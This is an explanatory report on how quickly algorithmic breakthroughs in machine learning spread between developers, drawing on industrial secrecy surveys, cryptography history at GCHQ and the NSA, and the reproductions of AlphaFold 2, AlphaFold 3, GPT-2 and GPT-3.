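# How quickly algorithmic breakthroughs in machine learning spread between developers

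## What an algorithmic breakthrough is and how its spread is measured

An algorithmic breakthrough in machine learning is a new method that greatly reduces the resources needed for a given capability or makes a new capability possible. The usual example is the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost every developer of language models has since adopted. Other developers can get a method by reading about it, copying released code, hiring someone who knows it, obtaining it through a leak or theft, or working it out independently. How quickly a method spreads determines how long a company can profit from a discovery and how soon a dangerous capability could pass from one developer to many.

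### The four inputs to a model

A machine-learning model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model does well on the training examples. To produce a model, a developer needs compute (chips and the arithmetic they carry out), training data, algorithms, and engineers who can keep a long training run going on thousands of chips. Part of the engineers' skill is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written descriptions leave out.

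This report uses "algorithms" in a broad sense. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as any technique, method or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Examples include network designs, ways of cleaning data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it cheaply. Insights range from a new prompt format that fits in a few sentences to a complete training pipeline that can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Even small ones can be very valuable. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that the core idea of the Transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

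This makes algorithms different from chips and model weights, which a developer might also want to protect. Someone has to buy and install chips, and copying weights means moving a very large file, but one engineer can give another an algorithm in a few lines of code or one conversation. A thief who copies the weights can run the model at once, whereas someone who learns a method must first train a model with it, using their own compute, data and staff. However, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, they can use the method in every model they build afterwards.

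### Compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose an old method takes 10^24 operations to reach 60% on a test, and a new one takes 10^23. The new method needs a tenth of the compute, so its efficiency gain is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C.

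A developer can use a tenfold efficiency gain to cut the cost of a training run from $50 million to $5 million. It can also keep the original budget and train a better model, which the old method would have needed 10^25 operations to produce. Researchers call this 10^25 figure the model's effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute actually used.

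The gain is written f(C) because it can change with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older kind of language network that the Transformer displaced. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance threshold and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They extended the curves to 2023 training budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. That estimate extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI considers a weakness of the study. If the pattern holds, a rival with little compute gains less from the same idea than one with a lot. A discoverer may also overlook an important method, since one that matters at scale can look modest in a small test.

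### Breakthroughs and small improvements

Most improvements are small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find many gains of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times. Thirteen gains of 1.2 times would together exceed one tenfold gain if they multiplied fully, but improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time, and most gave a gain of less than 2 times. When they combined the changes, they measured a total gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total, on a logarithmic scale where every tenfold gain counts the same.

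There is no agreed threshold at which an improvement becomes a breakthrough. A tenfold gain from a single idea is a reasonable one, given how rare Amodei says such gains are. Whether a gain comes from one large idea or many small ones matters for secrecy, because a single leak can reveal a large idea, while thirteen small ones may be spread across thirteen teams. A rival can also find different small ideas that add up to the same gain.

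Some breakthroughs have no obvious efficiency figure. Byrnes's examples are training on human ratings and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both changed what people could do with a model, and an efficiency multiplier measures only part of that change.

Better data is harder to separate out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10^19 operations per run, far below frontier scale, and they expect some recipe improvements to matter mainly in larger models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a company that matches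 a leader's score has learned the leader's method. It may instead have used better data or distillation, which means training its model on the leader's outputs. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, thinks followers stay within months of the frontier because they can extract data, but not training tricks, through a public interface.

### The stages of spread

A method that spreads from one developer to the rest usually goes through five stages.

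1. Outsiders learn that a result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens this to the four-minute mile: after one laboratory succeeds, the others know the effort can pay off and put people on it.
2. They learn the method, from a paper, a colleague, a leak or their own experiments.
3. They build a working version. Even a company that knew the whole recipe on the day of release would need a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.
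4. They reach parity, matching the original's results on stated tests. Only at this point does a working system count as a reproduction.
5. Somebody makes it cheap.

The last stage can go on for years. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of six and that better data, better algorithms and tighter engineering explain the rest. For recent models, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that this result depends on a few models whose training was unusually wasteful, and that without them the rate would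 be close to earlier estimates of about 3 times a year.

Developers can skip stages. A group that independently rediscovers a method has it before being told that the result is possible, and a group that distils a rival's model may match that model on a test without stage two. The gaps between stages also vary considerably, even among well-known cases such as AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures) and the first reasoning models.

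### Secrecy period, catch-up time and lead

The secrecy period is the time between a discovery and the moment outsiders learn that it exists or how it works. Catch-up time runs from that moment to the first reproduction. Together they make up the lead, the period when only the discoverer can use the advance. An independent rediscovery can end the lead during the secrecy period.

The measured speed of spread depends heavily on the dates chosen, as an invented case shows. Company A discovers a method in month 0. In month 8 it releases a model that uses the method and announces the model's scores without explaining how it achieved them. It publishes the method in month 12. Company B has a working but weaker version in month 17. Company C matches A's results in month 20, and a university group matches them in month 29 at a hundredth of the cost.

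| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A discovers the method (month 0) | C matches A's results (month 20) | 20 months |
| A releases its model (month 8) | C matches A's results (month 20) | 12 months |
| A releases its model (month 8) | B has a weaker version (month 17) | 9 months |
| A publishes the method (month 12) | C matches A's results (month 20) | 8 months |
| A publishes the method (month 12) | B has a weaker version (month 17) | 5 months |
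| A discovers the method (month 0) | A university group makes it cheap (month 29) | 29 months |

The same history can therefore give six different answers, from 5 to 29 months. The lead is 20 months, made up of an 8-month secrecy period and a 12-month catch-up time. If we count the secret as lasting until the method itself came out, the secrecy period is 12 months and the catch-up time is 8, but the lead is still 20 months.

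Companies announce products and papers, but outsiders rarely find out when the work behind them first succeeded. A lag counted from the release date therefore leaves out the secrecy period and makes the lead look shorter than it was. A follower may also have had its own version running for months before announcing it, which would make the lead look longer than it was.

General software progress also lets rivals match a breakthrough's original results without learning of it. Epoch AI's best guess is that better software of all kinds, including data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At the central rate, a rival would take one year to match the original result of a tenfold breakthrough using the same amount of compute as the discoverer. At twofold a year, it would take more than three years. The discoverer will usually have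 improved its own models by then, so the gap between the two companies' best models may be as wide as before.

### Three degrees of disclosure

How much work is left for followers depends on what the discoverer discloses.

If the discoverer publishes the method in full, outsiders complete the first two stages the same day. They still need compute, data and any know-how the paper leaves out.

If a developer announces a result without the method, other developers know there is something to find, and they can study the product for clues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "observability" for how much outsiders can learn about an insight in this way. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it reasoned at length, but outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle change to a training procedure.

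If the discoverer doesn't announce a new method, outsiders have no particular reason to look for it. They get it only through a leak, a theft, a departing employee or independent rediscovery. Evidence on such cases is scarce and biased, because researchers can study only the secrets that came out.

### An efficient general learning algorithm

These distinctions would matter far more than usual for one possible breakthrough, an efficient general learning algorithm. This is a hypothetical method that learns most things people can learn, using far less data and compute than current methods.

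The human brain is the usual evidence that an algorithm that learns from far less data may exist. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He argues that evolution could not have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is much too small to hold what a frontier model stores in terabytes of weights. People who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent, which counts against the objection that people also learn from huge amounts of sight and sound. Larger models would not close the gap either. By the standard formulas relating model size, data and performance, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data for the same result.

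None of this proves that the brain runs on one compact algorithm that an engineer could write down. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces that view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a simple, uniform structure. The opposing view is that evolution assembled the brain from many special-purpose mechanisms, in which case there may be no single algorithm to discover.

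How much compute such an algorithm would need is also disputed, and nobody can settle the question without having the algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system of human ability from scratch. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he says he relies mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and less on how little data it needs. His earlier post on artificial general intelligence, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, explains his reasoning about the compute needed to run such a system, rather than train it. Engineers replying to that post thought his estimate was far too low. One argued that limits on memory speed alone would require about a hundred such cards. Another arrived at 960 data-centre chips and perhaps $50 million. Byrnes answered that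 their estimates assumed copying the brain neuron by neuron, which a programmer would have no reason to do.

The cost of training would determine who could copy the breakthrough. Today a rival who learns a frontier method still has to pay for a frontier training run, and few can. At $50 million, many companies and most governments could afford to try. If a single gaming card were enough, Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. Catching up could then take only as long as writing and debugging the code, and nearly all of the discoverer's lead would come from keeping the method secret. Independent rediscovery would also be easier, because experiments would be cheap enough for anyone with an idea to run at home.

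The most important questions for the discoverer of such an algorithm are how long it could stay secret and whether that would be long enough to matter.

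## How long technical secrets lasted in other industries and in cryptography

Economists have surveyed manufacturers about how quickly their secrets leak and how much it costs rivals to copy them. The results are averages over mostly ordinary products, so they give a baseline for machine learning rather than a forecast. The nearest precedents for a secret algorithm come from cryptography, where government agencies kept several important methods secret for years before outsiders found them.

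### Surveys of manufacturers

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information on how the new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year. If a project takes three years to go from decision to market, rivals will typically hear of it by the halfway point and can start on their own version before the original is on sale. These estimates of how long information stayed secret are rough, because a firm cannot directly observe what its competitors know.

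Rivals who have the information still have to build the product. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured that step in 1981, and Mansfield summarises their findings in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. For each product, they compared the innovator's cost and time, from the start of applied research to launch, with an imitator's. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the researchers used the innovating firms' estimates for those.

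Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% or more than 100% of the time the innovator had taken. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's tacit knowledge from long experience with related products.

Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because it would have disclosed information the innovator was keeping secret.

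*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later counterpart to Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, uses citations to measure how quickly research ideas spread. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology from the same companies. These lags are longer than Mansfield's because they run until someone publishes new work that uses an idea, whereas he asked when rivals had the information.

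### Secrecy compared with patents and a head start

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked managers of American industrial laboratories how they protected the profits from their inventions. In 1994 they received 1,478 responses, from about 54% of the eligible laboratories they contacted. For each kind of protection, managers estimated the share of their laboratory's recent innovations for which it had been effective. More than one kind could protect the same innovation.

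| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Being first to market | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Manufacturing capability | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

Secrecy and being first to market ranked equally for products, but secrecy ranked clearly higher for processes. Cohen and colleagues explain that processes are less open to public scrutiny. A competitor can buy a new product and take it apart, but would have to get inside the factory to see a new process. Mansfield, in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, cites an earlier version of this argument by Richard Nelson, Merton Peck and Edward Kalachek, who stressed that firms often struggle to find out which processes a rival uses.

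The table is weaker evidence for that argument than it may look. Secrecy scored almost the same for products and processes, and it led for processes only because other kinds of protection scored lower for them. Cohen and colleagues did not ask how long secrets lasted, and their figures count every innovation equally, regardless of its value. Japanese managers who answered the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major kinds of protection.

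For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at ten American minimill firms, which make steel from scrap in small plants. He chose the four largest firms and picked six others at random. All ten traded process know-how with other mills, including some direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call an engineer at another firm, who would usually help if the information was useful but not vital to their own firm, and who expected help in return. Suppliers who came to repair equipment also noticed modifications and told others about them.

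One of these firms could roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and this earned it an extra $140 a ton. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining it to a competitor at a trade meeting. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had described it as an exception. Quanex banned plant visits and believed that this protected its know-how.

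A training method is a process in this sense, and the model is the product that customers see.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a matching private key, the only key that can unlock it.

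James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no workable mathematics for it. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who joined the agency in 1973, solved the problem that November, by his own account in about half an hour. His method relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. In 1974 a third employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line, although he didn't write up the simplest version until August 1976.

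Researchers outside the agency independently discovered the same methods. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in November 1976, together with a way of agreeing on a key that matched Williamson's. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical encryption system, now called RSA, that was essentially Cocks's method. A *Scientific American* column made it widely known that August. When GCHQ revealed in December 1997 that its staff had been first, almost 28 years after Ellis's report, the methods had been public for two decades.

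Secrecy also slowed GCHQ down. The agency took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's solution, while the MIT group found theirs five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper. This is only one comparison, and by 1977 computers were better and interest was greater. Still, Cocks solved the problem the same evening he started on it, so GCHQ's delay came largely from how few people had heard of the problem.

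### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker takes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how their encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these reveal information about the key.

IBM researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and they strengthened DES against it. DES became the US government's standard cipher. The US National Security Agency also knew about the attack, and IBM agreed with the agency to keep the reasons for the design secret, since explaining them would have revealed it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, found the attack independently and published it in 1990. They noticed that DES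 resisted it surprisingly well, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of the IBM team confirmed that DES had been designed to do so.

The full design of DES was public from 1975. Academics who examined it closely reported unexplained structure in its tables, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. Outsiders could study a cipher built around the secret for about 15 years before any of them published the reason for its design.

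| Method | Secret discovery | Open publication | Secrecy period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |
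| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years |

Independent rediscovery ended the secrecy in all four cases. The 16-year figure is a minimum for the NSA, because nobody outside the agency knows when its staff first found the attack. The sample is biased, since we know about these cases only because outsiders made the same discoveries and the original holders later confirmed they had been first. An agency may have older secrets that nobody has rediscovered, and many short-lived secrets were probably not interesting enough for anyone to record.

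### How often people make the same discovery

Rediscovery of this kind is common. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that it is discoveries by a single person that need explaining. People in a field share the same knowledge and work on many of the same problems, so several of them get close to an answer at around the same time. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more.

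Merton also thought that many discoveries look unique only because the other people working on them stopped when somebody published. Rivals who don't know about a secret discovery keep working on the problem, and if Merton is right, some of them will solve it.

Critics object that the count depends on how alike two discoveries have to be to be treated as the same. The historian Thomas Kuhn found that twelve people who reached parts of the idea of energy conservation between about 1830 and 1850 had said quite different things, which later physicists recognised as one principle. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that lists of multiple inventions put different devices under a single name. The share of inventions with several inventors falls from almost all to almost none as the description tightens from one as loose as "steamboat" to one that requires every detail to match. The lists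 also leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so we can't use them to estimate what share of discoveries people make twice.

To measure how long a secret lasted, it is more useful to ask when a rival could do the same thing with similar resources than when it made exactly the same discovery. Cocks, at GCHQ, had found a special case of RSA, while Diffie and Hellman had proposed digital signatures, which GCHQ had not thought of. A strict historian might count these as different discoveries, but by the practical test GCHQ's lead was over in 1977. In machine learning, a rival would also pass this test with a different method that gave the same efficiency gain.

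### The cryptography findings of 2026

In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

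The *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in October Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, a widely used kind of public-key system, and that OpenAI largely reproduced the finding in November (as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government have confirmed which standards are affected.

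If those dates are right, the second company was about a month behind the first. Whether the two discoveries were independent is less clear. "Separately found" suggests neither company knew of the other's work, while "largely reproduced" could mean OpenAI had heard there was something to find. Either way, both companies routinely test what their new models can do in cryptography, and two companies with similar models and similar tests are likely to find the same things at about the same time, much as Merton would have expected.

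*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the NSA and other US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The existence of these discoveries had stayed secret for only a month or two. The methods are still secret, but every other developer with a capable model now knows there is something to look for.

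### What carries over to machine learning

Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, yet they caught up with GCHQ in three to seven years. Machine learning has far more rival teams, and some have already worked out reasoning methods that the first developer had not published. More teams should mean shorter secrecy periods, but the need for compute should lengthen them. Cocks needed no equipment, whereas someone with an idea for a better training method may need thousands of chips to find out whether it works at scale. Compute would be less of an obstacle for an efficient general learning algorithm that ran on cheap hardware.

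Staff mobility is another large difference. GCHQ and NSA employees held security clearances, often stayed for their whole careers and could not discuss their work with outsiders. Machine-learning researchers change employers and meet competitors at conferences, so they are more like the steel engineers. For an ordinary training technique, Mansfield's figure of a year is therefore a better starting point than the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret. AI companies can also adopt a rival's technique faster than manufacturers could, because they can often run a new algorithm on the chips they already have. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to start using an important new technique, partly because they had to invest in new equipment.

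An employee who gave away GCHQ's methods would have faced criminal prosecution. Companies mostly rely on contracts and trade-secret law, which let competitors use anything they work out for themselves. Governments could impose stricter rules on AI research, and the US may be starting to do so in cryptography. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA may require security clearances for AI research in cryptography and a first look at the findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their work in the area. Anthropic and OpenAI objected in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Britain's secrecy laws had the same limit in the 1970s, when they bound Ellis, Cocks and Williamson but not researchers at Stanford or MIT.

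## Reproductions of published methods: AlphaFold and the GPT models

Developers sometimes publish how an advance works but hold back the code, the weights or the details of training. Their rivals then know that the result is possible and roughly how to get it, so these cases show how long rebuilding alone takes. The best-documented cases involve AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, which predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules, and OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

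### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists try to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. They compare their methods at CASP, a blind test held every two years. At CASP14 in late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy for most proteins.

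DeepMind outlined the system at the CASP14 conference but did not publish a paper until July 2021. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five ideas it disclosed:

- Give the network alignments directly, instead of statistics calculated from them. An alignment is a table of related proteins, lined up so that matching amino acids share a column.
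- Use attention, the main component of the Transformer, to relate amino acids that are far apart on the chain.
- Process the sequence and the distances between amino acids on two parallel tracks that exchange information.
- Refine the positions of the atoms in three dimensions directly.
- Train the whole network at once, from the input sequence to the final shape.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington had to work out the rest. They tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network, and a two-track version clearly beat their own CASP14 entry. Adding a third track for three-dimensional positions, which AlphaFold 2 handled only at the end, worked even better. They called the system RoseTTAFold.

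RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test, on 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after CASP14. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins. The paper came out on 15 July, so Epoch AI gives the lag as seven months.

RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins, so by a strict standard it wasn't a reproduction. Baek and colleagues think hardware may be part of the reason. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind also reported running several chips for days to make a single prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on a gaming graphics card, after an hour and a half of database searches. Baker's group had come second at CASP14, and a less experienced group would probably have taken longer to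 follow DeepMind.

### OpenFold

DeepMind's July 2021 release let other people run AlphaFold 2 but not train it. It included the weights, the code for making predictions and a written description of the training procedure, but not the training code or the alignments DeepMind had used. Anyone could in principle recompute the alignments from public databases, but a single one can take several hours. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, many groups therefore adapted DeepMind's weights instead of training their own model.

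Mohammed AlQuraishi, Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to rebuild the missing parts. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes the alignments they produced, which took more than four million hours of donated computing. These covered 140,000 protein chains of known shape and about 16 million groups of related sequences, from which they selected 270,000 for training. They trained OpenFold on 44 Nvidia A100 chips and announced its release in June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind's paper. The journal version of their own paper did not appear until May 2024, so dating the reproduction by it would add almost two years to the lag.

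To test whether OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2, its developers compared the two models on 90 protein segments from CASP15, the next round of the contest. OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the segments.

Ahdritz and colleagues relied partly on DeepMind's released weights to train OpenFold, however. AlphaFold 2's training procedure requires developers to train an initial model, then use its predictions as extra training examples for the final one. Training both models from scratch would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's weights to generate the extra examples. If DeepMind had published only the paper, the team would have had to pay to train the initial model too.

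Retraining also revealed things about the model that nobody could learn from the finished weights. The model reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. Fifteen short runs from different random settings gave nearly the same result, with an average accuracy of 0.866 on a standard measure, compared with 0.907 for the full run. Anyone copying the system can therefore use a short partial run to check whether the code basically works. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that the first full training run largely succeeded. In this case the written description was good enough, and most of the remaining work was in data and software.

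### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. The journal *Nature* published a detailed description with pseudocode (step-by-step instructions that a computer can't run directly) but no code. Scientists could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter.

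DeepMind responded by promising to release AlphaFold 3 to academics within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that they would have to apply for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial work. DeepMind also barred users from fine-tuning or distilling the model. Its terms for the weights had not changed two years later, according to the references in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026). The ban on commercial use gave drug companies a strong reason to want a reproduction.

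Several groups were already building one.

| System | Developer | Release | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 3 |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (preprint) | 8 |
| OpenFold3, first preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 17 |
| OpenFold3, second preview, with training data | OpenFold Consortium | March 2026 | 22 |

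The smallest team whose size is known built Boltz-1. MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that two graduate students led the work, with one research affiliate and two professors, and that it took four months. They released the model in the same month that DeepMind released its code, so they must have done most of the work from the paper. One of their biggest problems was the many inconsistencies in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of known structures. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of the students, said there was no shortcut to learning how to deal with them. That is tacit knowledge too, but it is general to structural biology, so a good outside group can already have it or acquire it without DeepMind's help.

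### Why full parity with AlphaFold 3 took longer

The MIT team reported that Boltz-1 was as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Later tests across more kinds of molecule were less favourable. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, which accompanied the March 2026 release, compares AlphaFold 3 with OpenFold3, Protenix, Chai-1 and two versions of Boltz, none of which matched it on every kind of molecule. The team competes with the other groups, but the result is fairly credible because the team found the same problem in its own model and rated the latest Protenix slightly higher than its own.

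The size of the gap depends on the task. OpenFold3 matched or outperformed AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on proteins bound to RNA. AlphaFold 3 was the best overall on proteins bound to drug-like molecules, where OpenFold3 often produced a good structure but failed to select it as its final answer. The clearest shortfall was in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. All the models improve with more attempts at the same problem, but over 1,000 attempts AlphaFold 3 improved more than the copies.

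AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold 3 was harder to copy than its predecessor partly because training for one kind of molecule can make the model worse at another. A team can match the original on proteins in a few months and then spend much longer balancing performance on the other kinds of molecules.

The training data was another obstacle. AlphaFold 3 needed about 100 times as much generated data as AlphaFold 2, including tens of millions of structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. By December 2025 the OpenFold3 project had used roughly $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone had cost about $15 million. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to the project, says generating the data took 40 million processor-hours. The method had been public since May 2024, but only a group with millions of dollars' worth of computing could rebuild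 all of its training data.

Some details were missing from the paper altogether. Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that AlphaFold 3's creators knew small tricks that appeared in neither the code nor the supplementary material, including technical settings for particular parts of the calculation. The second OpenFold3 report thanks the AlphaFold 3 team for "helpful discussions", so the teams seem to have shared some information in conversation.

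The OpenFold3 team's mistakes show why such details take so long to get right. Part of the first preview was supposed to check whether two pieces of a known structure belonged to the same chain, but it multiplied the chains' identification numbers instead of comparing them. Another error changed which pairs of atoms the model used to estimate its confidence. A program with errors like these still trains and gives plausible answers, and its developers may see only that it scores a little lower than the original. They then have to find out whether the cause is a bug, the data or a trick they don't know about.

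OpenFold also took longer partly because it wanted to publish everything another group would need to train the model from scratch, and it depended on computing donated by many organisations. Chai Discovery needed only four months for a less complete version, and companies could use Boltz-1 after six months because MIT released it under an open licence. The 22 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a well-funded company would need to copy AlphaFold 3 for its own use. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has meanwhile unveiled a closed successor, IsoDDE, with substantial gains in predicting how proteins interact, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

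### GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the 1.5 billion weights of the largest version because it was worried about misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released their own model of the same size. OpenAI had not published its training text, so the students collected a similar set of web pages. OpenAI released the withheld weights that November.

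Reproducing GPT-2 became easier in September 2019, when Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software for training large language models on many chips at once. Gokaslan later said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do it.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, but its design was similar. The main discovery was how much this increase in size improved the model.

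In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier investigated how other developers caught up. He studied nine models in detail, using their papers, his own cost estimates and conversations with people who had worked on some of them. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same design as the original, was trained from scratch, and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. He also recorded when someone first produced a better model, whatever its design.

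DeepMind's Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished it in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

Both numbers are imperfect measures of how long it takes to copy GPT-3. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before the GPT-3 paper came out, and one of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 had merely added "an organizational push". OpenAI had also delayed its paper by about four months, so its real lead over DeepMind was probably closer to 11 months than seven. DeepMind then held back the Gopher paper for an estimated nine months, so outsiders could not have known until December 2021 that it had caught up.

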